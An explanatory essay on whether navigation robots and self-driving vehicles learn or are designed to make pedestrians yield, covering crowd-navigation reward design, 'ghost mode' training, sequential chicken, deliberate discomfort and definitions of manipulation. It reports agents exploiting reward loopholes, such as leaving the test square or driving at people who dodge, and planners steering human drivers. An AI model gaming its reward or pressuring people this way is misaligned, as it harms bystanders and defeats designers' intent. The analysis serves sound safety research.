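People often make way for robots, so a robot that learns from experience might discover that the fastest way through a crowd is to drive straight at it. This steering would be unrequested, because the designer rewards the robot only for arriving, and it arrives sooner when people retreat. To prevent this, some roboticists hide their robots from the simulated people during training. There is much less evidence that robots would learn to push through people without this precaution.

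### The freezing robot problem

Robots in crowds are better known for freezing than for pushing through people. A robot that treats every person as a moving obstacle and will only follow a safe path may find none in a dense crowd, so it stops. *HiCrowd* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces this freezing robot problem to a 2010 paper by Trautman and Krause. *HiCrowd* also tested a planner that assumed each person would keep walking at a constant velocity and weighed progress towards the goal against closeness to people. In simulations with recorded pedestrians who did not react to the robot, the planner ran out of time in 15% of runs.

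A person in the same crowd would keep walking and expect others to adjust. RL might teach a robot to do the same without anyone writing down the rules that crowds follow, but the robot would need a lot of practice.

The robot in *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (Li and Garcke, 2026) was fine-tuned for around 12 million turns of a quarter of a second each, which would take about five weeks of non-stop driving in a real crowd. *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* (Akalin and Loutfi, 2021) points out that long sessions tire people and wear out hardware. Most researchers train in simulation instead, although human behaviour is hard to simulate.

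Simulated people commonly follow one of two sets of rules. In the social force model, each person moves as if pulled toward her goal and pushed away from other people and obstacles. Under Optimal Reciprocal Collision Avoidance (ORCA), each person makes part of the adjustment needed to avoid a collision and relies on the other party to make the rest. Neither set of rules accounts for people who are distracted by their phones or who deliberately refuse to give way.

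### When pushing pays

Liu, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Intention Aware Robot Crowd Navigation with Attention-Based Interaction Graph*, trained a robot to cross a simulated 12 m square with up to 20 people in it. The robot received a reward of 10 for reaching its goal and −20 for a collision.

Suppose that this robot and one person are on a collision course. If the robot drives straight on, it earns 10 when she dodges and loses 20 when she doesn't. It can also go around her, which is safe but slower, so that discounting cuts the reward for arriving to 9. (With a discount factor of 0.99, that is a delay of about ten turns.) If p is the chance of a collision, driving straight on is worth

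10 × (1 − p) − 20 × p = 10 − 30p

This is more than 9 whenever p is below 1 in 30.

| Chance that she fails to dodge | Straight on | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9 |
| 1 in 100 | 9.7 | 9 |
| 1 in 30 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 in 10 | 7 | 9 |
| Certain | −20 | 9 |

A larger penalty for collisions lowers the threshold but does not remove it. With a penalty of −100, pushing still increases the robot's expected reward if fewer than 1 in 110 people fail to dodge. If simulated people always dodge, no penalty is large enough to discourage pushing. Simulated people can dodge that reliably. When Zhu and colleagues tested five navigation methods among simulated people who followed ORCA and reacted to the robot, the collision rate was 0.00 for all five.

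This toy case leaves out two other terms in Liu and colleagues' reward. The first rewards progress towards the goal, which hardly changes the comparison because both routes cover the same net distance. The second penalises the robot for intruding on places where the software predicts people will be. The penalty is 10 if a person is predicted to be there one turn later, 5 if two turns later, and so on. A single penalty of that size would outweigh the gain of 1 from pushing, so the full reward discourages pushing more than the toy case suggests. However, once a person starts to step aside, the software predicts that she will be somewhere else and the penalty shrinks, so a robot could still gain by pushing when people dodge early.

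### Hiding the robot

Liu and colleagues removed the incentive by making the robot invisible to the simulated people, who dodged each other but not the robot. They wanted to prevent an aggressive policy in which the robot "forces all humans to yield". In the toy case, this puts the robot in the bottom row of the table, where it receives a penalty of 20 for driving at someone.

In August 2026, Li and Garcke kept the same setting for the same reason. Other researchers hide the robot during training and make it visible for the tests. *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (2026) does this to make the robot take "full responsibility" for avoiding people. *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (2026) calls this ghost mode.

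People who cannot see a robot may walk into it even when it has stopped, so the designer has to decide how much to penalize the robot for these collisions. The ghost-mode design sets the penalty at −50 for an active collision and only −3.5 for a passive one. It also gives a small reward for yielding, with a speed threshold of 0.1 m/s and a zone extending 1.5 m from the robot.

Some simulators don't hide the robot from the pedestrians. In *Robot Navigation in Constrained Pedestrian Environments using Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the simulated pedestrians follow ORCA, which takes the robot's position into account and assumes the robot will do its share of the avoiding. This was meant to approximate mutual cooperation, but a robot in such a simulator can also learn to leave the avoiding to the pedestrians.

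A hidden robot has the opposite problem, because it never learns that people cooperate. If a group filled a corridor from wall to wall and walked towards the robot, real people would probably open a gap. But the robot trained only with people who would walk right into it, so it backs away or stops. Hiding the robot may therefore bring back the freezing that RL was supposed to fix.

Training robots among pedestrians who don't react to them may do little harm in practice. *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space* (2026) trained robots among replayed pedestrians, who walked as they had in the original videos whatever the robot did. These robots still did well in tests with pedestrians who reacted to them. Robots trained among reacting pedestrians that followed the social force model did substantially worse, while those trained among pedestrians that followed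 Trajectron++, a model that learns from data how pedestrians move, did about as well.

Robots trained among simulated people who followed the social force model may have done poorly because they learned to rely on people dodging them. But the people simulated with Trajectron++ also reacted to the robot, and training among them did not cause the same harm. The social force model may instead have been a poor imitation of pedestrians.

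However, *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (Jiang, Kulic and colleagues, 2026) found that the most realistic models of human behaviour did not consistently produce the best robots. The study compared models for training robots to drive on a motorway and to take an object from someone's hand. Even when the researchers knew exactly how people would behave in the test, training with people who behaved differently sometimes worked better. So models in which people ignore the robot are not necessarily bad for training, even though they are unrealistic.

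A compromise would be to train robots among both people who dodge and people who don't. Jafari and colleagues describe work by Sen and others that trained robots among simulated pedestrians with a wider range of behaviour and found that they outperformed robots trained only among ORCA pedestrians. In the toy case, pushing is no longer the better strategy once more than 1 person in 30 refuses to move. The robot could still learn to tell the two kinds of people apart and push only those who give way, which would arguably be worse than pushing everyone.

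Hiding the robot in the simulator also protects people only if the robot stops learning before it meets them. People on a real pavement can see the robot, and in Seoul they consistently gave way to delivery robots. If a robot kept learning among real people from a reward for quick deliveries, it could learn that they move out of its way, which the simulator had hidden from it.

### Evidence of pushing

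Liu and colleagues' remark explains a precaution, but they did not measure what a visible robot would have learned. There is better evidence that robots can succeed in navigation tests by taking shortcuts the designers overlooked. Li and Garcke found that in 16.1% of the successful runs with Liu and colleagues' method, the robot left the 12 m square, which the rules did not forbid, and so could bypass the crowd. When Li and Garcke added walls, counted touching them as a collision and retrained the robot, its success rate fell from 87.0% to about 74.5%.

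This shortcut may not come from learning. A robot that followed ORCA, with no learning, left the square in 31.8% of its successful runs. Any robot that keeps turning away from people near the edge may drift out. The shortcut is also the opposite of pushing, since the robot gets away from people instead of making them move.

Agrawal, Dengler and Bennewitz (2024) came closest to testing for pushing in *Evaluating Robot Influence on Pedestrian Behavior Models for Crowd Simulation and Benchmarking*. They fitted a social force model to recordings of real pedestrians near a robot, with a separate force for the robot's effect on them. They ran each simulated scene with and without this force, and measured how far the robot diverted people using the Fréchet distance, which is roughly the widest gap between two paths as you trace both from start to finish.

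One of their RL robots learned among people who dodged it, with no penalty for diverting them. It therefore had the opportunity that Liu and colleagues had been careful to remove. A second RL robot had such a penalty, and the other two used conventional planners. These are the average diversions over 100 runs, in metres:

| Scene | RL, no penalty | RL, penalty | Dynamic window planner | Velocity obstacle planner |
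|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way pavement | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Crossing flows | 1.32 | 1.25 | 1.57 | 1.29 |
| Cutting across a flow | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Inside a closing circle | 4.43 | 4.72 | 5.67 | 4.38 |
| Through a standing crowd | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.79 |

The robot with no penalty diverted people about as much as the conventional planners did. If it had learned to force its way through, it should have diverted them noticeably more. This result comes from a single trained robot with a top speed of 0.5 m/s, so faster robots, or robots trained with other rewards, might still learn to push. But the result counts against the idea that any robot will learn to push if simulated people give way.

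*Socially Integrated Navigation* (2024) found more evidence of a conflict between how well a robot navigates and how it affects people. In its simulations, a robot with access to a history of people's movements navigated better but entered their personal space more often and delayed them more. The paper's preferred robot, which adapted to individuals, did better on both navigation and its effect on people, so better navigation does not have to make things worse for them. But a designer who looked only at the robot's own performance could have chosen the version that was worse for people.

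Zhu and colleagues' results show how much a robot can depend on being dodged. They tested the same five methods with simulated people who reacted to the robot and with recorded pedestrians who did not. These are the percentages of runs that ended in a collision with scenes from ETH-UCY, a collection of real pedestrian recordings:

| Method | People react | People do not react |
|---|---|---|
| HiCrowd (RL with a planner) | 0 | 12 |
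| Planner alone | 0 | 9 |
| ORCA | 0 | 26 |
| Liu and colleagues' policy (RL) | 0 | 44 |
| SARL, an earlier policy (RL) | 0 | 71 |

All five would have looked perfectly safe in a test where people reacted to the robot. When nobody dodged, the two policies in which RL controlled the robot directly collided most often. ORCA also collided in about a quarter of runs, so relying on other people to move is not unique to RL.

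Liu and colleagues' policy was trained on a robot that simulated people couldn't see, so it had no chance to learn that people would move out of its way. Zhu and colleagues also had to convert its commands for a robot that cannot move sideways, which may have made it clumsier. In one simulated scene, the robot headed straight for its goal while an oncoming crowd was still beyond the range of its sensors, then ran into the crowd and forced groups of people to split up. Hiding a robot in training can stop it from learning to push through people on purpose, but it can still blunder into them and make them get out of its way.

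A better test would train the same robot twice with the same reward, once visible to people and once hidden from them. Both versions would then have to get past some people who give way and some who do not. If only the robot trained while visible drove at the people who gave way, and it went around the others, it would have learned to exploit yielding.

### Robots that are supposed to move people

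Sometimes the robot's job is to move people, as with the evacuation controller that Chen and colleagues proposed. A natural reward would be the number of people who get through the exit per minute. Hiding the robot wouldn't help here, because it could affect the flow only if people reacted to it. The controller's performance would depend on how realistic its simulated people were, so the exit-corridor measurements by Chen and colleagues are useful. A reward for total flow would also ignore who has to wait, so the robot might learn to delay one group to benefit another.

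A robot can also beep to ask people to move. Qiu, Yao and colleagues (2022) trained such a robot in *Learning to Socially Navigate in Pedestrian-rich Environments with Interaction Capacity*. They argued that it is neither safe nor efficient for a robot in a crowd to do all the avoiding. They labelled 10,000 simulated situations by hand as calling for a beep or not, and trained a neural network to imitate their judgement. RL taught the robot only how to drive, while the network controlled when it beeped.

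They compared this robot with one that never beeped and one that beeped whenever somebody was within 1 m. In one type of scene, eight pedestrians and the robot started at random places among obstacles. In the other, they started in a circle.

| | Success, random start | Turns with a beep | Success, circle | Turns with a beep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never beeps | 67% | none | 56% | none |
| Beeps within 1 m | 96% | 62% | 78% | 82% |
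| Imitates human labels | 88% | 10% | 86% | 16% |

Beeping helped a great deal, but the simulated pedestrians were programmed to react to beeps. Real people may be less cooperative. Museum visitors, for example, stood in front of the robot Rhino to make it sound its horn again.

Qiu and colleagues also tested L2B, an earlier method by Nishimura and Yonetani in which the robot does learn when to beep by RL. In every comparison, the L2B robot beeped less often than the one that imitated human labels. With eight pedestrians and random starts, it beeped on 5% of turns, against 9%, and reached its goal in 51% of runs, against 77%. In one scene, it turned away from a nearby pedestrian and took a long way round, while the other robot beeped at once and drove straight on.

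The more forceful behaviour here came from human judgement rather than trial and error. Nishimura and Yonetani designed L2B's reward to balance safety against efficiency, so a robot rewarded only for speed might well have beeped more.

### Rewards for leaving people alone

The agent in the alley gained reward when a person backed away. An earlier robot, built by Mitsunaga, Smith and colleagues in 2008 and described in *Adapting Robot Behavior for Human-Robot Interaction*, instead adjusted its behaviour to reduce people's discomfort, which it judged from their gaze and how they shifted about.

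This reward gives a robot no incentive to drive anyone down an alley, since the robot would lose reward with every step the person took. Its weakness is that it uses movement as a sign of discomfort. The robot may rate someone who stands stiffly because she has nowhere to go as more comfortable than someone who relaxes and shifts her weight.

Agrawal and colleagues' penalty targets pushing more directly. On every turn, the simulator predicts where each nearby person would move next with and without the robot there. The robot loses reward in proportion to the distance between the two positions. In the toy case, pushing is no longer the robot's best choice once the penalty for forcing someone to dodge exceeds 1. This holds even if people always dodge, in which case a larger collision penalty would have no effect.

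The penalty had a modest measured benefit on the two-way pavement, where it reduced the average diversion from 0.78 to 0.69 m, but it made matters worse in the closing circle, which was not part of the robot's training. The penalty also depends on the accuracy of the model behind it. When Agrawal and colleagues used their model to predict the paths of real people near a robot, the predictions were off by 0.59 m on average, several times the improvement on the pavement. Robots in the model can only repel people, so it cannot represent someone who approaches a robot out of curiosity.

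Kou, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *RLSLM*, instead used a map that gives every point around a person a discomfort value. The value rises close to her and is higher in front of her than behind, with numbers fitted to earlier behavioural experiments. Their virtual agent earns reward for getting closer to its goal, loses reward for passing through uncomfortable places and loses a fixed 1 for each step.

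The researchers had 30 people wear headsets, stand among virtual figures while the agent walked past, and rate their comfort from 1 to 5. The average rating for RLSLM was 4.21, 1.12 higher than for the better of two rule-based methods. In a separate test with 42 simulated layouts, the agent walked in front of the person in 5. Without the part of the map that depends on which way the person is facing, it did so in 23.

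These results show that people like the agent's paths, but not that the agent would avoid pushing through people. The participants stood still and the agent's path was fixed in advance, so nobody could give way, and the agent could not have taken advantage if they had. The reward also penalizes discomfort but does not forbid it. The penalty for one person's discomfort is at most 0.5 per step, half the penalty for an extra step of walking. If we ignore discounting, the agent should accept up to two steps at the highest level of discomfort to avoid one step of detour. The designers can raise the discomfort penalty, but when they made it four times as high, the agent became too cautious.

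HiCrowd gives the robot something better to do than push. It looks for a group of people who are going roughly its way and joins them. The RL part chooses a point for the robot to follow, and a conventional planner gets it there while keeping it away from people. The extra reward for each group is

speed match × direction match × closeness

and the robot receives the highest score among the groups it can see. Each factor is 1 for a perfect match and falls towards 0. A robot that moves exactly like a group and stays 1 m from its nearest member scores 0.37. If its heading is off by 15 degrees, the score drops to 0.14, and for driving into an oncoming group it is practically 0.

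This makes pushing less rewarding without penalising it, because a robot that forces its way through an oncoming crowd loses the reward for following but still earns the one for arriving. In the simulations, following the crowd was also faster. With recorded scenes and people who reacted, HiCrowd took 19 seconds on average, compared with 26 for Liu and colleagues' policy and 43 for ORCA. When Zhu and colleagues removed the reward for following, the robot took longer to learn but still ended up following crowds. In a dense crowd with a clear direction, a robot rewarded only for arriving may therefore have little to gain from pushing, though it would have more to gain where everyone is coming the other way.

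The closeness factor is highest right next to a person, so the reward encourages the robot to tailgate, and only the planner holds it back. In the simulations, the robot's average closest approach to anyone was between 1.35 and 2.30 m, depending on the test. Someone with a robot close behind her might speed up or step aside, and the reward would not penalize the robot for it.

Zhu and colleagues also sent the robot across a busy science museum 20 times during a holiday, often with about ten people nearby. They saw no collisions or freezing, even when it drove against the flow. For safety, the robot moved on its own only while a person walked with it and held its handle, so some visitors may have made room for the person rather than the robot.

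## Could self-driving vehicles use closeness to make pedestrians yield?

If a self-driving car always stops for pedestrians, anyone can hold it up by stepping in front of it. In trials of self-driving minibuses in La Rochelle, France, and Trikala, Greece, people did this on purpose several times a day. In *Space Invaders*, Camara and Fox (2020) proposed that a vehicle could discourage them by coming close enough to make them uncomfortable.

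The proposal comes from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose outcomes depend on what others choose. The vehicle would follow a strategy its designers had worked out in advance, so unlike the agent in the alley, it would not have to learn by trial and error that people dislike closeness.

### Sequential chicken

In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If neither swerves they crash, which is worse for both than losing. A pedestrian and a car that are about to reach the same spot at the same time have a similar problem. Fox, Camara and Markkula (2018), in *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, modelled it as a series of small games, known as sequential chicken:

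1. The pedestrian and the car approach the point where their paths cross. The model divides their paths into squares and time into turns.
2. On each turn, both choose at the same moment whether to move one square (slow) or two (fast). They cannot swerve, stop or signal.
3. If one goes slow and the other goes fast, the tie is broken. The faster one passes first, and neither needs to slow down again.
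4. If both make the same choice, they are still level and play again, closer to the crossing point.
5. Every turn costs both players time. If they reach the crossing point together, both also pay the much larger cost of a crash.

The solution works backwards from the end. If the car is y squares from the crossing point and the pedestrian is x squares away, the next position is (y−1, x−1), (y−1, x−2), (y−2, x−1) or (y−2, x−2). Once the values of those four positions are known, they define a one-turn game, and solving it gives the value of (y, x).

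When the two are level, the best strategy for each is to yield at random, with a probability that rises towards one half as they get closer. Yielding is never certain, so there is always some chance that neither yields and they crash.

A simplified game with a single turn shows why the car needs this chance. Suppose that yielding costs the pedestrian 2 seconds. Pressing on costs her nothing if the car yields, and the equivalent of C seconds if it does not. If the car presses on with probability q, then pressing on costs her q × C on average, and she does better to yield only when

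q × C > 2

A car that always yields has a q of 0, so she should never give way to it. With enough pedestrians who reason like this, the car never moves, which is the freezing robot problem. The table gives the lowest q that would make her indifferent, for three invented values of C:

| If neither yields | Cost to her (C) | How often the car must press on |
|---|---|---|
| Serious collision | 1,000,000 s | 1 time in 500,000 |
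| Light bump | 100 s | 1 time in 50 |
| Uncomfortable closeness | 4 s | 1 time in 2 |

### Replacing the collision with discomfort

Taken literally, the first two rows imply that a designer should program a car to hit people occasionally. Camara and Fox reject this as unethical and illegal. They prefer something like the third row, where a small, frequent penalty replaces a rare, severe one. Their review, *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* (2022), mentions other small penalties under discussion, such as sounding a horn to embarrass people or squirting them with water, but closeness needs no extra equipment.

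The drawback, also shown in the third row, is that the car has to impose a milder penalty more often on people who don't give way. A fleet that used discomfort as the penalty would therefore cause a lot of it.

Closeness also has to stay unpleasant after people learn that the car will never hit them. The minibus trials suggest it may not, because the people who stepped out were relying on the minibuses not to hit them. However, the minibuses were designed to yield, so the trials do not show how people would react to one that kept coming for another few metres. People in Seoul made way for delivery robots without seeming to mind their closeness. If a car's approach is unpleasant mainly because it might end in a collision, the discomfort could fade as people get used to a car that always stops in time.

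### The zone where a pedestrian has to trust the car

How close is close for a car? Camara and Fox answer with two distances. The first is the distance the car needs to stop:

d_crash = v₂t₂ + v₂² / (2a₂)

Here v₂ is the car's speed, t₂ its reaction time and a₂ how hard it can brake. The first term is the distance it covers before braking starts, and the second is the distance it covers while braking. The other formula gives the distance beyond which the pedestrian can get across in time without any help from the car:

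d_escape = v₂t₁ + w₂v₂ / v₁

The pedestrian takes t₁ seconds to react and then, walking at speed v₁, needs w₂/v₁ seconds to cross the path of a car of width w₂. The car approaches at speed v₂ the whole time.

Take a car 1.8 m wide that travels at 8.3 m/s (30 km/h) and brakes at 6.9 m/s², a pedestrian who walks at 1.4 m/s, and reaction times of 1 second for both. Then

d_crash = 8.3 + 8.3² / 13.8 ≈ 13.3 m

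d_escape = 8.3 + 1.8 × 8.3 / 1.4 ≈ 19.0 m

If a pedestrian is in the car's path and less than 13.3 m away, neither she nor the car can prevent a collision. Beyond 19.0 m, she can get out of the way in time. Between those distances, she cannot get clear but the car can still stop, so she has to trust it to do so. Camara and Fox call this range the trust zone and equate it with Hall's social zone, although Hall's begins at 1.2 m and theirs at 13.3 m.

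A car's threat to a pedestrian can work only in the trust zone. Beyond that zone, her safety doesn't depend on what the car decides. Within the crash distance, the car can no longer avoid hitting her, so it can't spare her in return for giving way. Camara and Fox write that an agent in the trust zone has power over the other person because it can start to do harm and still take it back.

The formulas assume that she is in the car's path or determined to cross it. Someone waiting on the kerb can avoid the collision at any distance by staying there. The zone is also sensitive to the numbers:

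| Change to the example | Trust zone begins | Trust zone ends | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3 m | 19.0 m | 5.7 m |
| Car reacts in 0.2 s | 6.7 m | 19.0 m | 12.3 m |
| Pedestrian walks at 0.7 m/s | 13.3 m | 29.6 m | 16.4 m |
| Car brakes half as hard | 18.3 m | 19.0 m | 0.7 m |

A car with faster reactions than a human driver would have a larger zone for threatening people, because it could come closer and still stop. The zone shrinks at higher speeds because braking distance grows with the square of speed. In this example, the zone disappears at about 64 km/h.

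Camara and Fox also used their 2020 version of the formulas with a car moving at walking pace, 1.1 m/s, to imitate a second pedestrian. The zone then ran from 1.16 to 3.65 m, close to Hall's social zone. They think this explains why Hall found the distances he did. But the calculation kept the 2 m width they had used for the road. If the second pedestrian is half a metre wide, the outer edge falls to 2.15 m and no longer matches Hall's.

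### Fitting the model to traffic

For *Space Invaders*, Camara and Fox used recordings of human drivers and pedestrians to estimate how unpleasant pedestrians find a car at each distance. The recordings covered 58 encounters staged by actors and 48 picked from drone footage of a real crossing in Germany. Camara and Fox measured unpleasantness in seconds of waiting, and assumed that a pedestrian crosses if having the car that close is less unpleasant than waiting for it to pass.

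Of the curves they tried, a hyperbola fitted both sets best:

discomfort = k / distance

where k is a constant. Halving the distance doubles the discomfort, so the cost climbs steeply just in front of the car.

The predicted trust zones did much worse. Camara and Fox compared them with the distances below which every pedestrian stopped and above which every pedestrian crossed:

| Recordings | Predicted zone | Observed zone |
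|---|---|---|
| Actors | 7 to 15 m | 14 to 45 m |
| German crossing | 6 to 17 m | 10 to 31 m |

They attribute the gap partly to using one average speed for all the cars and to guessing reaction times. The observed limits are also rough, because one very cautious or very bold pedestrian can shift them, and a larger sample contains more such people.

A more basic limitation is that the hyperbolic curve includes the harm of being hit, which Camara and Fox treat as the discomfort at a distance of zero. The data don't distinguish a pedestrian who waits because she dislikes having a car nearby from one who waits because she might die. The curve therefore does not show how much discomfort would remain to act as a penalty if people knew that the car would stop.

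In 2025, Camara and Fox dropped the assumption that the pedestrian already faces the way she needs to go. If she has to turn first, the time she needs to get clear is

reaction time + turning time + width / walking speed

In the worked example, a pedestrian who faces the car and turns at 1 radian (57 degrees) per second needs about 1.6 s to turn sideways. The car covers another 13 m in that time, which moves the outer edge of the trust zone from 19 to 32 m. The zone therefore extends farther in front of and behind her than at her sides. If she turns while walking, as people usually do, the simulated zone is egg-shaped, like the personal space found in many experiments.

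The 2025 paper compares these shapes with earlier findings and has no new measurements of people. The shapes match best when reaction times are near zero, which Camara and Fox defend by arguing that people have already noticed each other when such an encounter begins. For the car in the example, near-zero reaction times would shrink the zone to between 5 and 11 m, even though the earlier formulas already gave zones too small for real traffic.

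### From board games to a real vehicle

To set C, the penalty for a crash, Camara, Fox and their co-workers had people play sequential chicken, first as a board game and then by walking towards each other. In the walking experiments, only 11% of actions departed from the best strategy, but people behaved as if a crash were only as bad as losing about 3 seconds. *Game Theory, Proxemics and Trust for Self-Driving Car Social Navigation* (Camara and Fox, 2022) attributes this to the safety of the laboratory, where participants treated the task as a competition. When people met a virtual car in virtual reality, avoiding it mattered to them almost infinitely more than saving time. The design of a self-driving car would therefore depend heavily on which experiment was used to set C.

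*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) describes the first test with a real self-driving vehicle. The vehicle carried one passenger and never exceeded 0.2 m/s. The researchers told pedestrians to put one foot on every floor tile, to slow them by a similar factor. Each of 27 volunteers crossed the vehicle's path 20 times, knowing that it would sometimes let them pass and sometimes try to go first.

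The vehicle's software solved the whole game before the first crossing. Then, twice a second, it checked whether the vehicle and the pedestrian were about to arrive together. If so, it picked full speed or half speed at random, using the solution's probabilities for that position. It did not learn from the volunteers. Because the software removed pedestrians from the images the vehicle used to detect obstacles, the passenger had to keep a handle held down during the drive and let go to stop the vehicle in an emergency.

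Of the 5,773 recorded moments, 572 were conflicts in which the game applied. The pedestrian went first in 57% of these and the vehicle in 43%. This split is poor evidence of how well the threat worked, because the experimenter started the vehicle closer each time the pedestrian went first and further away each time the vehicle did. That procedure would push almost any vehicle towards going first half the time.

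The timing of people's yielding is better evidence for the model. Hardly anyone had yielded 4 m before the crossing point, and nearly everyone had by the time they reached it, even if the vehicle had not. Sequential chicken closely reproduced this pattern when the penalty for a crash was set to 3 seconds. The vehicle had played with a penalty of 100 seconds.

Three seconds is an implausibly small penalty for being run over. Soni and Fox suggest that people were partly avoiding an invasion of their personal space, which would carry a much smaller penalty than an injury. But the vehicle was also very slow, and the volunteers knew that someone would stop it. The passenger had to do so three times, and the volunteers involved said that they had been testing the passenger on purpose. In the simplified game above, a penalty of 3 seconds would require the car to keep going two times in three.

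The experiment did not compare the vehicle with one that always yielded or one that kept a polite distance. It therefore shows that a model can describe how people yield to a very slow vehicle, but not that the vehicle's threat made them yield more often.

### Planning around a human driver

A self-driving car can also influence how other people drive. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) objected to cars that predict where other drivers will go and then stay out of their way. They argued that a car's actions change what those drivers do, whether or not the designer accounts for it, and that the car could use this effect in its planning.

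Their method has two stages. The first is inverse reinforcement learning, which works out from a person's behaviour what rewards she seems to be pursuing. This gives the car a reward function R_H for the human driver. In the second stage, the car considers its possible plans and predicts her best response to each one. Sadigh and colleagues write the quantity that the car maximises as

R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(x, u_R))

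where x is the present situation, u_R is the car's plan, u_H* is her predicted response and R_R is the car's own reward. A conventional planner treats her as a moving obstacle, so it merges behind her. This one merges ahead of her because it expects her to brake.

The planner also blocked two lanes to make a driver move into a third, and reversed slightly at a junction to get her to go first. Nobody had written these manoeuvres into the program. Sadigh and colleagues also ran a user study, which suggested that the car could change real people's behaviour as planned.

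The designers requested some of this steering, since they could make a particular effect on the driver the car's goal. But the car also cut in because doing so got it to its own destination sooner. Roboticists fear this kind of unrequested steering from reinforcement learning, but here it came from planning with a model of the driver. The model already predicted that people would brake, so the car did not need thousands of encounters to learn this.

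A car can learn how people differ by pushing them a little. In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), the car inches forward at a junction to test whether it can go through. Its reward includes the drop in its uncertainty about the human driver, for example about her driving style or whether she is paying attention. This probing gave the car more information than passive observation did.

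*Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) describes a simulated self-driving car that first tested how fast the driver behind it wanted to go. If her preferred speed was above a cutoff, such as 23 m/s, the car pressured her to change lanes by slowing down beside a gap in the next lane, and she did. A car that only observed her would have estimated her preferred speed as no higher than its own, because she was stuck behind it.

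The car's reward determines whose interests this serves. A 2020 overview of research by Sadigh's group, published in the National Academies' *Frontiers of Engineering*, presents the influence as a way to make traffic safer. *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging* (2018) instead proposes that the car should count the other driver's reward along with its own. Such a car would still cut in when the other driver lost little by braking, but it would not do so every time it could save itself a second.

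### Is deliberate discomfort defensible?

Waiting until the last moment to brake, in order to make a pedestrian yield, is dangerous if the car miscalculates when it must brake. Suppose the car in the worked example starts braking 14 m from a pedestrian in its path, based on an assumed deceleration of 6.9 m/s². If a slippery road halved that deceleration, the car would still be doing about 20 km/h when it reached her. A car that slowed down as soon as it detected her would have had a margin for this error.

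The pedestrian may not respond as planned either. *Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction in Shared Space* (2024) describes a man who was startled to find a vehicle close behind him, and recommends that vehicles keep the distances people expect. In Soni and Fox's trial, the model predicted that pedestrians within the last metre would yield about half the time, but almost all of them did. The researchers think some may have frozen in surprise. Freezing amounts to yielding only if the pedestrian is still on the kerb, because someone who freezes in the road remains in front of the car.

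People who walk slowly would bear most of the risk. In the example, a pedestrian walking at 0.7 m/s depends on the car for her safety from almost 30 m away. If the car's calculation used 1.4 m/s instead, it would wrongly treat her as able to keep herself safe at 25 m. Sequential chicken currently gives every pedestrian the same preferences. A designer could give slow walkers more room, but the car would first have to recognise them, and frailty is not always visible.

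Camara and Fox reply that human drivers already use threats to get pedestrians out of the way, and that some of these threats end in collisions. They argue that a machine that only invaded people's space would be safer. This is a good argument against holding self-driving cars to a standard that no human driver meets, but they compare the proposal with an aggressive driver. Compared with a car that stops, the proposal adds risk and discomfort, which the time saved has to justify.

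It is unclear how much time that would be. People who keep stepping in front of a vehicle delay its passengers, and the vehicle would be useless if it could never move. But stopping it completely would take a large crowd in which everyone exploits the car, whereas the minibuses met deliberate interference several times a day. A town could handle that by adding a crossing with lights or accepting a slower bus. The case for continuing to move toward pedestrians is stronger for a delivery vehicle in a packed shopping street, where it would also be moving slowly enough to do less damage.

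Pedestrians have no say in whether vehicles use closeness to make them yield. In their 2022 review, Camara and Fox write that engineers have almost no precedent for building something that deliberately harms members of the public, even slightly and for the benefit of others. They liken the proposal to Facebook's experiment of showing some users sad news without their consent, which drew wide criticism. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform in England and Wales, considered sequential chicken in its work on self-driving vehicles, but Camara and Fox still describe the legal status of such small harms as unclear.

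The review also raises the possibility of modelling each pedestrian whom a vehicle meets repeatedly. Such a model could protect someone who needs longer to cross, but the vehicle could also use it to identify who gives way most easily, so that timid people would wait more often than bold ones. Soni and Fox suggest that later versions of their controller could adjust to the costs inferred from pedestrians' behaviour. If a vehicle kept adjusting this way on public streets, it would learn how much pressure to apply from the reactions of the people it was pressuring, as the agent in the alley did.

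## When does steering people through discomfort count as manipulation?

Kastanis and Slater subtitled their paper *An Avatar Learns to Manipulate the Position of People in Immersive Virtual Reality*. Researchers often use "manipulate" to mean just "change", as Kastanis and Slater do elsewhere in the paper when they mention experiments that manipulate a display's frame rate. But saying that someone manipulates people is usually an accusation. Discomfort alone can't justify that accusation, because a guard who stands close to someone to move him out of a doorway causes discomfort openly.

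### What philosophers mean by manipulation

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reviews the philosophical debate and finds no agreed definition of manipulation. It draws on a survey by the philosopher Robert Noggle, who describes three common accounts of manipulation: that it bypasses a person's reason, that it tricks them, and that it pressures them.

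On the first account, a manipulator gets people to act without engaging their judgement, for example by startling them. This definition may be too broad, because many people would not call a gruesome picture of a smoker's lungs manipulative, even if it tells the viewer nothing new and works entirely through disgust.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019) instead define manipulation as hidden influence. As Carroll and colleagues quote them, a manipulator intentionally and covertly influences someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how that person makes them. Manipulation therefore differs from persuasion, in which the person knows that somebody is trying to change their mind, and from coercion, which leaves them only one acceptable option and relies on them being rational enough to take it.

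Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) object in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* that some manipulation is not hidden. People who are being guilt-tripped often know exactly what is happening and give in anyway. The pressure account explains guilt trips better, but it doesn't clearly distinguish manipulation from coercion.

Carroll and colleagues do not choose between these accounts. They describe four features that a definition for AI systems could use:

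- **Incentive:** the system earns more reward in training if it changes what people do.
- **Intent:** the system acts on that incentive systematically, not by chance.
- **Covertness:** people are unaware of how the system is trying to influence them.
- **Harm:** the influence leaves someone worse off.

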